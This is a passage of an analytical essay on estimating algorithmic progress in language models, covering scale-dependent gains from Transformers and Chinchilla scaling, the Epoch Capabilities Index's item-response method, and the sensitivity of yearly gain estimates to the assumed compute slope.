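| Compute (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM used it | Gain if the Transformer used it |
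|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7× | 15× |
| 10^18 | 26× | 91× |
| 10^20 | 93× | 540× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 365× | 3,600× |
| 2 × 10^25 | 2,800× | 62,000× |

The published exponents are rounded to three decimal places. With the other coefficients unchanged, that rounding alone means the 3,600× figure could be anywhere from about 1,600× to 8,200×. All but the top rows are also extrapolations. Epoch AI pointed this out about the first version, in which the Transformer runs went up to 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17.

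The last row is there because the study's "frontier" is a trend line through notable models, and the largest models were well above it. At the scale of GPT-4, also from 2023, the same two lines give a gain of 62,000×, so the total depends heavily on which models count as the frontier.

Among the changes the team tested at several scales, only the switch from LSTM to Transformer clearly altered the slope. The team built a "Retro Transformer" by undoing four later refinements at once, and its line was almost parallel to the modern one. The lines for Transformers trained with Adam and with an older optimizer were also almost parallel to each other. Ho and colleagues had already warned that their estimate for the Transformer might be too low, because the architecture may have given developers a better way to use large amounts of compute.

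If this is right, large developers gained much more from the Transformer than small ones did, and laboratories can miss an important invention in small tests. In the first version of the study, the Transformer's estimated advantage was only about 6× at 10^15 FLOP. Another architecture might perform worse than its predecessor at that scale and still overtake it at larger ones.

### Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's

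The second gain that grows with scale comes from changing how developers spend their compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for choosing the size of a model. In its adjusted form, the best number of parameters grows as *C*^0.73 and the amount of training text as *C*^0.27, where *C* is compute. A developer with 100 times more compute should then make the model 29 times larger and use 3.5 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that both should grow at about the same rate, so this developer should increase each about tenfold. They trained a model, Chinchilla, this way, and it beat larger models that had used similar compute.

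To estimate the gain from switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla law gives the true loss for any combination of model size and amount of training text. They calculated the loss of a model trained according to Kaplan's rule, then the compute needed to reach the same loss with the Chinchilla rule. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule calls for about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, which is less than one token per parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. The resulting gain at this level of compute is 3.7×.

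Their formula gives a gain of about 2.6× at 10^16 FLOP, almost no gain around 10^19, and about 18× at 10^24. The rules agree near the middle of this range and diverge on both sides. So this gain also depends on scale, though it doesn't come from a simple change of exponent.

The formula uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, which turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 training runs from the position and color of dots on a chart in the original paper, refitted the curve, and found that the printed constants fit the data badly. Rounding the exponent on training text from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone distorted the predicted error from limited text by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, which the original team confirmed.

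Because of the mistake, the original constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20. The refitted constants give about 20, in agreement with the two other methods in the original paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed this recommendation. Using the refitted constants in the Kaplan-to-Chinchilla calculation, however, lowers the gain from 3.7× to about 2.4× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and from 18× to about 8× at 10^24 FLOP.

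The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, which they didn't. For GPT-3's compute, the rule calls for about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens. With the refitted constants, switching to the Chinchilla rule at that scale would have reduced the compute needed by about 5.5× for a developer who followed Kaplan's rule exactly, but by only about 1.6× for the actual GPT-3.

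Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs to investigate why Kaplan's team had got a different rule from Chinchilla's. Kaplan's unadjusted exponent for model size was 0.88, and they got 0.84 to 0.86 when they copied his setup. Counting the compute in the model's last layer, which Kaplan had left out, lowered the exponent to about 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually, lowered it further to 0.60. When they also tuned the batch size and optimizer settings for each model size, they got 0.50 on one dataset and 0.52 on the other, close to Chinchilla's 0.5.

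All three causes distort small runs more than large ones. The last layer accounts for a large part of a small model's compute, and a small model can reach its optimal training length before a long warm-up ends. Kaplan's team extrapolated to large models from small-model measurements that contained these errors. Gundlach's team counts the correction of Kaplan's result as one of the gains in its total, but it also extrapolates from small models, so its estimate could have similar errors.

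### The same models against two references

When a gain grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference method. Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute and changes nothing else. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its models' efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by 63% a year. The yearly improvement relative to dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, is 0% because the gain over them stays at about 2×.

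The 63% figure agrees reasonably well with the two fitted lines. The study assumes that frontier compute grows 4.2× a year. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM rises by about 49% a year if the LSTM's compute grows at that rate, and by about 75% if the Transformer's does.

Steven Byrnes gives a simpler example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026. In his example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, and nobody invents anything in between. Attributing progress to the date would still produce an estimate of an extra tenfold improvement over those seven years, or nearly 40% a year. Byrnes finds it very confusing to call this algorithmic progress, since the algorithms in the example didn't change.

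I think both references are legitimate, but forecasters have to use one consistently. In the published fits, reducible loss falls by 19% with either a tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute or a 24-fold increase in an LSTM's. The LSTM needs the larger increase because its loss falls more slowly as compute grows. Applying the LSTM's 24-fold increase to the Transformer's steeper line gives a fall of 26%, which is wrong because it counts the Transformer's better slope twice.

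### How much depends on the slope

The two fitted exponents differ by only 0.026. When Gundlach and colleagues made that difference 25% smaller or larger, the total of 3,360× fell to 485× or rose to 35,860×. With the lines anchored another way, the range was 17× to 2.16 million×.

The two ranges differ because the effect of changing a line's slope depends on which point is held fixed. The published fits roughly reproduce the first range if the LSTM's line pivots around 10^16 FLOP, and the second if the coefficient 39.7 stays the same, which puts the pivot at a single FLOP. The first range is the more sensible test, since a corrected line should still pass near the measurements. Its ends differ by a factor of 74, but averaged over eleven years they correspond to gains of 1.75× and 2.6× per year. The experiments therefore constrain the yearly rate much more tightly than the total, provided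 that the lines stay straight far beyond the data.

A 25% error in the difference would not be surprising. The team fitted the lines only to results from 10^16 FLOP upward, so if the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17, the LSTM's slope is estimated from less than a tenfold range of compute. Over that range, an error of 1.5% in the reducible loss at one end, or about 0.05, would change the difference by 25%. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warm-up and better tuning each lowered the loss of their smallest runs by as much as 0.5.

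Tuning errors can bias the result in either direction. If the small LSTMs were badly tuned, the LSTM's true scaling line is flatter than the fitted one, and the Transformer's advantage grows faster than the study estimates. If the larger LSTMs were badly tuned, the advantage grows more slowly. Gundlach's team gave both architectures the same tuning effort, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. The team acknowledges that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slopes.

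The Transformer's exponent is better supported. Porian and colleagues got about 0.1 in a similar setup, close to 0.093. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants imply 0.154, but they used different training text and divided it into tokens differently. The total uses the lower exponent for the switch from LSTMs and the higher one for the switch to Chinchilla's rule. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in setup and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions.

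Results from the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer offer a rough outside check on the fitted lines. As Sanderson and colleagues calculate, a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP translated at least as well as a rival trained with 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of 23×. A larger Transformer matched an ensemble of convolutional networks with 52 times less compute. The fitted lines predict gains of about 145× and 310× at those scales, about six times the calculated gains. The comparison is loose, since it concerns translation and the rivals were not plain LSTMs, but the translation results also show a larger gain at the larger scale.

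### Progress at constant compute

If most of the gain came from using the same inventions at larger scale, algorithms would have improved much more slowly with constant compute. Tillman estimated the difference from the first version's figures in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, written in August 2026 for the research organization Forethought. Efficiency rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen 155× at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The doubling time would have been about 13 months instead of about 7, or 1.9× a year instead of 3.5×.

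Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch from the LSTM to the modern Transformer. At 10^18 FLOP, the fitted lines give this switch a 91× gain, which leaves less than 2× for everything else in those eight years. These figures leave out most of what developers do after pretraining. The study also ran no experiments on better data, which a later section covers.

Gains may also depend on scale more strongly than Gundlach's team assumed. They gave mixture of experts a constant gain of 2×, but Forethought cites two studies in which its advantage over dense Transformers grows with compute. The studies disagree about the size of that advantage, as one estimates 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20. If either is right, the 0% in the earlier example should be positive. The benefit of data filtering may instead shrink as compute grows and eventually disappear.

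Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. Tillman expects it to grow, because a model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds, and very small models may almost never succeed. He calls the evidence suggestive at best.

Slower progress at constant compute in the past suggests slower progress if compute stops growing. But Tillman adds that if each new scale makes different inventions useful, the past is also a worse guide to what researchers will find at scales nobody has reached. He argues that a cap on the size of training runs would work better than expected by people who assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year regardless of scale.

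Gains that appear only as compute grows can't easily explain some recent progress. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data is the more likely cause.

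## Putting different benchmarks on one capability scale

The regressions and experiments described so far measure loss, so they leave out most of what developers do after pretraining. Benchmark scores reflect that work, but Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as models come to answer nearly every question correctly. A longer record therefore requires linking old tests to new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this with a statistical model that puts the ability of AI models and the difficulty of tests on the same scale. Epoch AI now uses the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results arrive.

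### Floors and ceilings

In March 2023, GPT-4 solved 92% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K but only 1% of the problems in OTIS Mock AIME, a set modelled on a mathematics contest. GPT-5, in August 2025, solved 87% of the contest problems and 25% of FrontierMath, a much harder set. GPT-5 could have beaten GPT-4 by at most 8 percentage points on GSM8K. FrontierMath is too hard to compare early models, since the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on it, although GPT-2 was far more capable.

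Scores near either end are also imprecise measurements of ability. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* treats every score as a reading with an error bar, whose width depends on where the model sits on the benchmark's curve. On the S-shaped curve Ho and colleagues use, an error of one percentage point in a score of 95% shifts the estimated ability about five times as far as the same error in a score of 50%. In practice, scores vary less near the ends, so the difference is smaller. With the noise formula Epoch AI now uses, the error bar on estimated ability is a little over twice as wide at 95% as at 50%.

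### Capability, difficulty and slope

Ho and colleagues assume that the score of a model on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The logistic function σ is almost linear around that point and flattens toward 0% and 100%. The benchmark's slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. It is unrelated to *k*, the slope that links capability to training compute.

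Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on its index, but with different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability well, but only over a narrow range. WeirdML covers a wider range less sharply.

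The formula comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The theory is usually applied to answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI had run a few of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions and collected the other results from outside sources. Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They didn't use release dates or compute figures in the fit, so the method doesn't force capability to rise over time or with compute.

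### Joining two tests through one model

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a newer model scores 88% on it. If the test's difficulty is set at 0 and its slope at 1, the old model has a capability of 0 and the newer one a capability of 2, because σ(2) is 0.88.

The newer model also takes a hard test and scores 12%. If this test also has a slope of 1, its difficulty is 4, which is 2 units above the model's capability, since σ(−2) is 0.12. A third model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, so its capability is 1 unit above the test's difficulty, at 5. The third model is therefore 5 units ahead of the old model, even though the two have no test in common.

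However, one shared model can't reveal the hard test's slope. Other slopes fit the same four scores perfectly:

| Slope of the hard test | Its difficulty | Capability of the third model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 |

A second shared model would determine the slope, but only as precisely as its own scores allow. If it scores 95% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one, the slope is about 1 and the third model's capability is 4.8. If it instead scores 93% on the easy test, which is still near the ceiling, the slope is about 1.7 and the third model's capability falls by a whole unit, to 3.8.

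The example also required choosing a difficulty and slope for the easy test. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The estimates changed very little when they used other benchmarks to fix the scale.

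Epoch AI's index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the older Rosetta Stone scale equals roughly 24 index points. The best models in the Rosetta Stone data improved by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 index points. Epoch AI later estimated a pace of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared.

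### How well the scores predict results

Ho and colleagues measured how closely the formula reproduced the scores on each benchmark using R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. They had also used these scores to fit the parameters, so this is mainly evidence that a single number can summarise the results, and weaker evidence that the number would predict results on a new test.

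The other check used data from outside the fit. METR estimates a *time horizon* for each model, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models METR had tested, then predicted the rest with an R² of 0.85. Predictions from GPQA Diamond alone, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath had the 0.97 figure, but on only about ten models.

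Time horizons and capability scores have both risen steeply with time, so a high correlation was likely anyway. It is more informative that the combined score tracked time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. Nobody can repeat this check independently on the current index, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists METR's time horizons among the inputs.

### One number for ability

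The formula gives each model a single capability score, as if a model that was better at coding were also better at everything else. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false. They cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two patterns explained most of the variation in nearly the same benchmark scores. One closely matched the general capability score. The other was strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which Burnham named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models tended to show it.

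The errors of the Rosetta Stone fit show the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher.

Such differences can reverse a ranking. Epoch AI measures them by recalculating each model's capability from benchmarks in a single field. A list of its recent work, *Alexander Barry*, gives results from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but in software engineering Claude led 167 to 164. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, six points above its software score, a gap equal to about five months of progress at 14 points a year.

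If each company keeps its specialities and the mix of tests stays the same, these differences mostly add noise to a long trend. If the mix changes, they distort the trend. For example, when new benchmarks concentrate on whatever the latest models do best, the general score rises faster than it would have with the old mix. Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software can't show how large this effect is, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, as *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

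### Few models link old tests to new ones

Ho and colleagues had about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The missing scores are not spread evenly, because developers rarely run old tests on new models, and old models would fail most of the new tests.

For example, only five models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME in the data that Epoch AI published: two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1-8B. They scored 82–92% on GSM8K and 1–7% on OTIS Mock AIME. All five are near the ceiling of one test and the floor of the other, the same situation that caused the error in the invented example above. The fit therefore relies on tests of intermediate difficulty to connect the two.

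A wrong score for one model affects mainly that model, but a badly estimated link between old and new tests shifts every later model in the same direction, which distorts the trend no matter how many models are on each side. Ho and colleagues tested for this by removing benchmarks at random. Over 100 repetitions, the median pace of progress was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of results between 0.43 and 0.64, so the result doesn't seem to depend on any one benchmark. But a random selection has roughly the same mix of old and new tests as the full set, so an error shared by most of the newer tests would still affect the results.

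Adding the sparse data from before 2023 had a larger effect, lowering the estimated pace from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Progress may really have been slower in those years, or there may be too few scores to compare the early models reliably with later ones. Epoch AI leaves pre-2023 models out of its index for lack of data.

### Different prompts, tools and effort

Many scores come from developers and independent leaderboards, which test models in different ways. A model's score can depend on the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use, and how much reasoning it may do before answering. Epoch AI says that people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, which makes it hard to tell why two results for the same model differ.

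Unrelated differences of this kind add noise, much of which averages out over a large collection of scores. Changes that affect most new models, such as greater reasoning effort, are more serious. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 36% of the OTIS Mock AIME problems without extended reasoning and 78% with it. Its index score rose from 138.1 to 142.5 with no change in training, as much as the best models gain in nearly four months. Older models had no such setting, so part of the rise in capability scores comes from extra computation used to answer questions, which training compute doesn't include.

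Epoch AI now takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across all the settings in its data. This is reasonable for measuring a model's best performance, but it gives recent models, which people often test at several levels of effort, more chances of a lucky result.

Developers may also publish only their most flattering results. Epoch AI responds that it runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, especially for older benchmarks, where scores come from developers' reports.

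### Tests that no model does well on

The difficulty of a new test is hard to estimate while every model fails it. For a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 2% puts a model 18.5 index points below the test's difficulty, and a score of 0.5% puts it about 25 points below. On a 200-question test, those scores differ by three correct answers. Ho and colleagues think that, for this reason, their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

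While all scores on a benchmark are near zero, an error in its estimated difficulty has little effect on capability estimates, because models of very different ability would all fail it. But if the estimated difficulty is still too high when a model first does well, that model's capability is overestimated until other models have taken the test. The most recent part of a trend, which people most want to know about, is therefore the least reliable.

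Mistakes in a benchmark cause the opposite error, because they can make progress appear to stop while models are still improving. Reviewers found faults in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's three easier tiers, so even a perfect model would score only about 57%. Epoch AI rescales scores so that the highest achievable result counts as 100% and, on multiple-choice tests, random guessing counts as zero.

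### Counting the same test twice

The Rosetta Stone fit gives each benchmark score equal weight, whether the benchmark has 30 questions or 16,000. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately would roughly double its influence, even though no model had answered any new questions. Ho and colleagues list this as a flaw and suggest that future work use results from individual questions.

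The current index has this problem. FrontierMath accounts for four of the 59 benchmarks, because Epoch AI lists its easier and harder tiers separately and each group has an old and a new version. When a model has taken both versions, only the newer score counts, but the easier and harder tiers still count as separate benchmarks.

Doubling a benchmark's weight changes the trend only if models have progressed at a different pace on that benchmark than on the others. For example, giving extra weight to mathematics in a period when models were improving unusually fast at it would make general progress look faster than it was.

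### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described an index of nearly 40 benchmarks. By December 2026 it covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The formula is unchanged, but in November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which estimates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best value. A model's published score is the average of its plausible capability values, and the published interval covers the middle 90% of them.

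The new fit also lets some benchmarks be noisier than others and assumes that scores vary less near 0% and 100%. A model needs at least four rescaled scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. This excludes models whose only results are near a benchmark's floor or ceiling, where scores give little information about capability.

These changes improve the error bars, but they are still calculated on the assumption that the formula is right. They do not account for the possibility that ability has several dimensions or that the mix of tests has drifted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no error bars because Epoch AI fixed their scores by definition, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

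Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so a model's score can change when other models take new tests. An early version of the index put OpenAI's o3 at about 144, six points below GPT-5. A later version put it at 147, three points below, although neither model had changed. Part of the shift may have come from combining results across reasoning settings, but comparisons between models with similar scores depend on the version of the index.

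### What a point means

Epoch AI says that single index scores are "meaningless by themselves" but that differences between models' scores are meaningful. It describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about, such as time horizons, need not rise linearly with the index.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that equal distances on a capability scale need not be equal improvements, because the assumed curve determines the distances. Temperature scales also have an arbitrary zero and unit, but a degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale.

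On the logistic curve, for example, going from 50% to 73% counts as the same improvement as going from 73% to 88%. On a straight line, the second step would be only two-thirds as large. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), so the data can't show which spacing is correct.

Lewis considers the choice between these curves a fairly minor problem. The index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, and any reasonable curve would give a similar overall picture. His main complaint is that the index requires every benchmark to have the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. If the shapes can differ, the scores still establish the order of the models but not the distances between them. Educational researchers have met a similar problem when joining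 tests for children of different ages. Whether children's progress seems to speed up or slow down with age depends on the method.

Ho and colleagues offer several ways to interpret the units. One is to compare scores with those of familiar models. For example, o1-mini is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Another is to convert capability into a time horizon, and Epoch AI also converts index values back into expected benchmark scores. These conversions make scores easier to interpret, but they don't establish that the units are equal in size. In a fit that included earlier models, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0, although many people had found the second step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the second step seem smaller, or that the early data were too sparse.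 Lewis thinks the assumed curve produced the distances, so there is no discrepancy to explain.

The disagreement affects how to interpret the apparent acceleration in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterward. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks appeared around the same time, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. The formula corrects for steeper slopes if all the curves have the same shape, but Lewis suspects that the new benchmarks also made the scale favor what reasoning models do well. He calls his evidence far from conclusive because the slopes could differ for other reasons.

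Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including time horizons. Lewis replies that METR's tasks similarly join an easier set to a harder one, so the two results may share an error. Also, when Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. Reasoning models were a real advance, and some acceleration is likely, but the estimate that progress doubled in speed depends on how the scale is spaced.

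Ho and colleagues also argue that many uses of the scores, including estimates of algorithmic progress, don't require knowing what a unit means. This is true if only the size of the unit is uncertain. Doubling every score doubles both the points that a new method adds and the points that tenfold compute adds, so the compute-equivalent gain stays the same.

If the scale is uneven, equal score gains can be equivalent to different increases in compute. Suppose tenfold compute adds 10 points to weaker models and a new method adds 10 points to stronger ones, but 10 points at the top of the scale represent only as much improvement as 5 lower down. The method is then equivalent to about 3× more compute, not 10×. Ho and colleagues combine measurements from different parts of the scale in this way when they estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year.

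## How the assumed slope sets the yearly gain

The estimate of 6× a year comes from how much the capability of the best models would have risen each year if training compute had stayed the same, and from the slope that links capability to compute. Ho and colleagues measured the slope on twelve models from one company, Meta. The slope is the main reason their estimates range from 1× to 50×.

### From capability scores to 6×

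They assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

Here *C* is the capability score on the Rosetta Stone scale and *F* is training compute. The term *b* measures how capable a model is for its compute, and better algorithms or data raise it. Because the logarithm is natural, *k* is how much *C* rises when compute grows about 2.7-fold.

Ho and colleagues first estimated *k* from models that differ in compute but share algorithms and data. They used LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, which Meta released in several sizes each, and fitted a line through each family. The average slope was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units. That is roughly the difference between GPT-4 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

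With *k* fixed, they calculated *b* for every model whose compute they knew, and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year among frontier models. To match one year's gain, an older method would need exp(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, times as much compute. They left out distilled models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate with total factor productivity, which economists calculate as the economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Algorithmic progress is likewise the improvement that remains after subtracting the effect of compute. This remainder includes the benefit of longer reasoning when a model answers.

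### The published variants

Ho and colleagues repeated the estimate with several slopes and two definitions of the frontier. The usual definition includes the models that set capability records. The alternative includes the models with the highest *b* at the time, some of which can be small, cheap models that never set a record.

| Source of the slope | *k* | Yearly gain, capability records (95% interval) | Yearly gain, highest *b* (95% interval) |
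|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three families | 0.168 | 6× | 9× |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) | 8× (6–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) | 4× (3–6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) | 30× (20–40) |
| Four families, with distilled models included | 0.1625 | 5× | 4–30×, depending on the family |
| All models pooled | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1–6.5) | 3.5× (2.6–4.8) |

The intervals are too narrow because they reflect the scatter of *b* around its trend but treat the slope *k* as exactly known, although each family's slope comes from only four models. In the last column, the intervals for LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 don't even overlap.

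Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the flat slope for LLaMA 3.1. If Meta had distilled the smaller models from the largest one, the smaller models would be unusually good for their compute, which would explain the slope. But as far as the researchers know, Meta didn't do this, so they had no strong reason to exclude the family. Including distilled models adds a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a slope of 0.15.

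The 9× figure for the models with the highest *b* is probably less reliable than the 6×. Selecting the highest values favors models whose compute Epoch AI underestimated, and models that learned from a stronger one (distillation) without their developers disclosing it. Ho and colleagues note that even a record-setting model such as OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled.

### Why pooling the models lowers the estimate

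Fitting one line through all the models uses far more data than fitting a separate line through each family. But later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting a line through models from different years counts some of the algorithmic improvement as an effect of compute. This makes the slope too steep, and less of the rise in capability is counted as algorithmic progress.

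In the extreme case, there would be one model a year, with compute growing 4.5-fold and capability rising by 0.55 units each time. The pooled line would have a slope of 0.55/ln(4.5), or 0.37, and compute growth would account for the whole rise in capability. The estimated algorithmic gain would be 1×, meaning no progress, however much the algorithms had improved. The bias is smaller in the actual data because companies release models of many sizes every year.

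Ho and colleagues also fitted compute and release date together, which allows capability to rise over time at constant compute. They estimated a gain of 20× a year, with an interval of 7× to 40×. Capability at constant compute rose by 0.37 units a year in this fit, which implies a slope of about 0.12. Including the date removes the bias from pooling, but compute rose over time, so the two effects are hard to separate, as in the regressions on loss. Ho and colleagues use the 20× estimate only as a rough check.

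A simpler comparison from Epoch AI has the same weakness as the pooled line. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI converted the difference in scores into a gain of 2–5× a year, using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores across OpenAI's earlier models. Those models also came from different years, so the slope partly reflects better algorithms, and the estimate is probably too low.

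### A small error in the slope

The effect of *k* is easier to see with the formula written another way. Let frontier capability rise by *g* units a year while compute grows *G*-fold. Compute accounts for *k* × ln(*G*) of the rise, which leaves *g* − *k* × ln(*G*) for algorithms. Dividing by *k* and taking the exponential gives

yearly gain = exp(*g*/*k*) / *G*

The yearly gain from algorithms is the factor by which compute would have to grow each year to produce the whole rise in capability by itself, divided by the factor by which compute actually grew.

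Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Their other figures imply that compute grew about 4.5-fold, since (0.55 − 0.297)/0.168 is 1.51, the natural logarithm of 4.5. These values give the following results, which are an illustration, since *g* and *b* come from slightly different sets of models:

| Slope *k* | Growth in compute needed to explain the whole rise | Yearly algorithmic gain |
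|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 12× | 2.7× |
| 0.20 | 16× | 3.5× |
| 0.168 | 26× | 6× |
| 0.12 | 98× | 22× |

The results are close to the published ones, so differences in *k* explain nearly all the variation between the families. Lowering the slope by 40%, from 0.20 to 0.12, multiplies the gain by six. Even a 10% error in either direction from a slope of 0.168 would change the estimate to 4.4× or 8.4×.

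Growth in compute matters less because it is outside the exponential. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* earlier recommended 4–5×. The implied 4.5× is therefore reasonable. The algorithmic gain would be 6.6× if compute grew 4× a year and 4.4× if it grew 6×.

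Like the slope, the pace of capability is in the exponent, so the estimated gain is sensitive to it. The pace's 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year corresponds to gains of 3× to 12×. The choice of period has an even larger effect. Ho and colleagues measured a pace of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterward. With the same slope and growth in compute, the first pace would mean a gain of 1.8× and the second 13×, so about doubling the pace raises the estimated gain about sevenfold.

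These calculations also require *g* and *G* to describe the same models. Epoch AI finds that the best non-reasoning models gained only 6 index points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. A slope of 0.168 means about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, so fivefold yearly growth in compute would by itself have added more than 6 points a year. The compute used by record-setting models probably grew more slowly than that in those years, even if the largest training runs kept growing on the longer trend. Otherwise, the calculation implies that algorithms got slightly worse.

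In February 2026, Anson Ho, the study's lead author, wrote for Epoch AI that his best guess was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. At a pace of 0.55 units a year, slopes between 0.25 and 0.10 are enough to produce that whole interval. He also finds 10× hard to reconcile with how little architectures have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's.

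### The same calculation with time horizons

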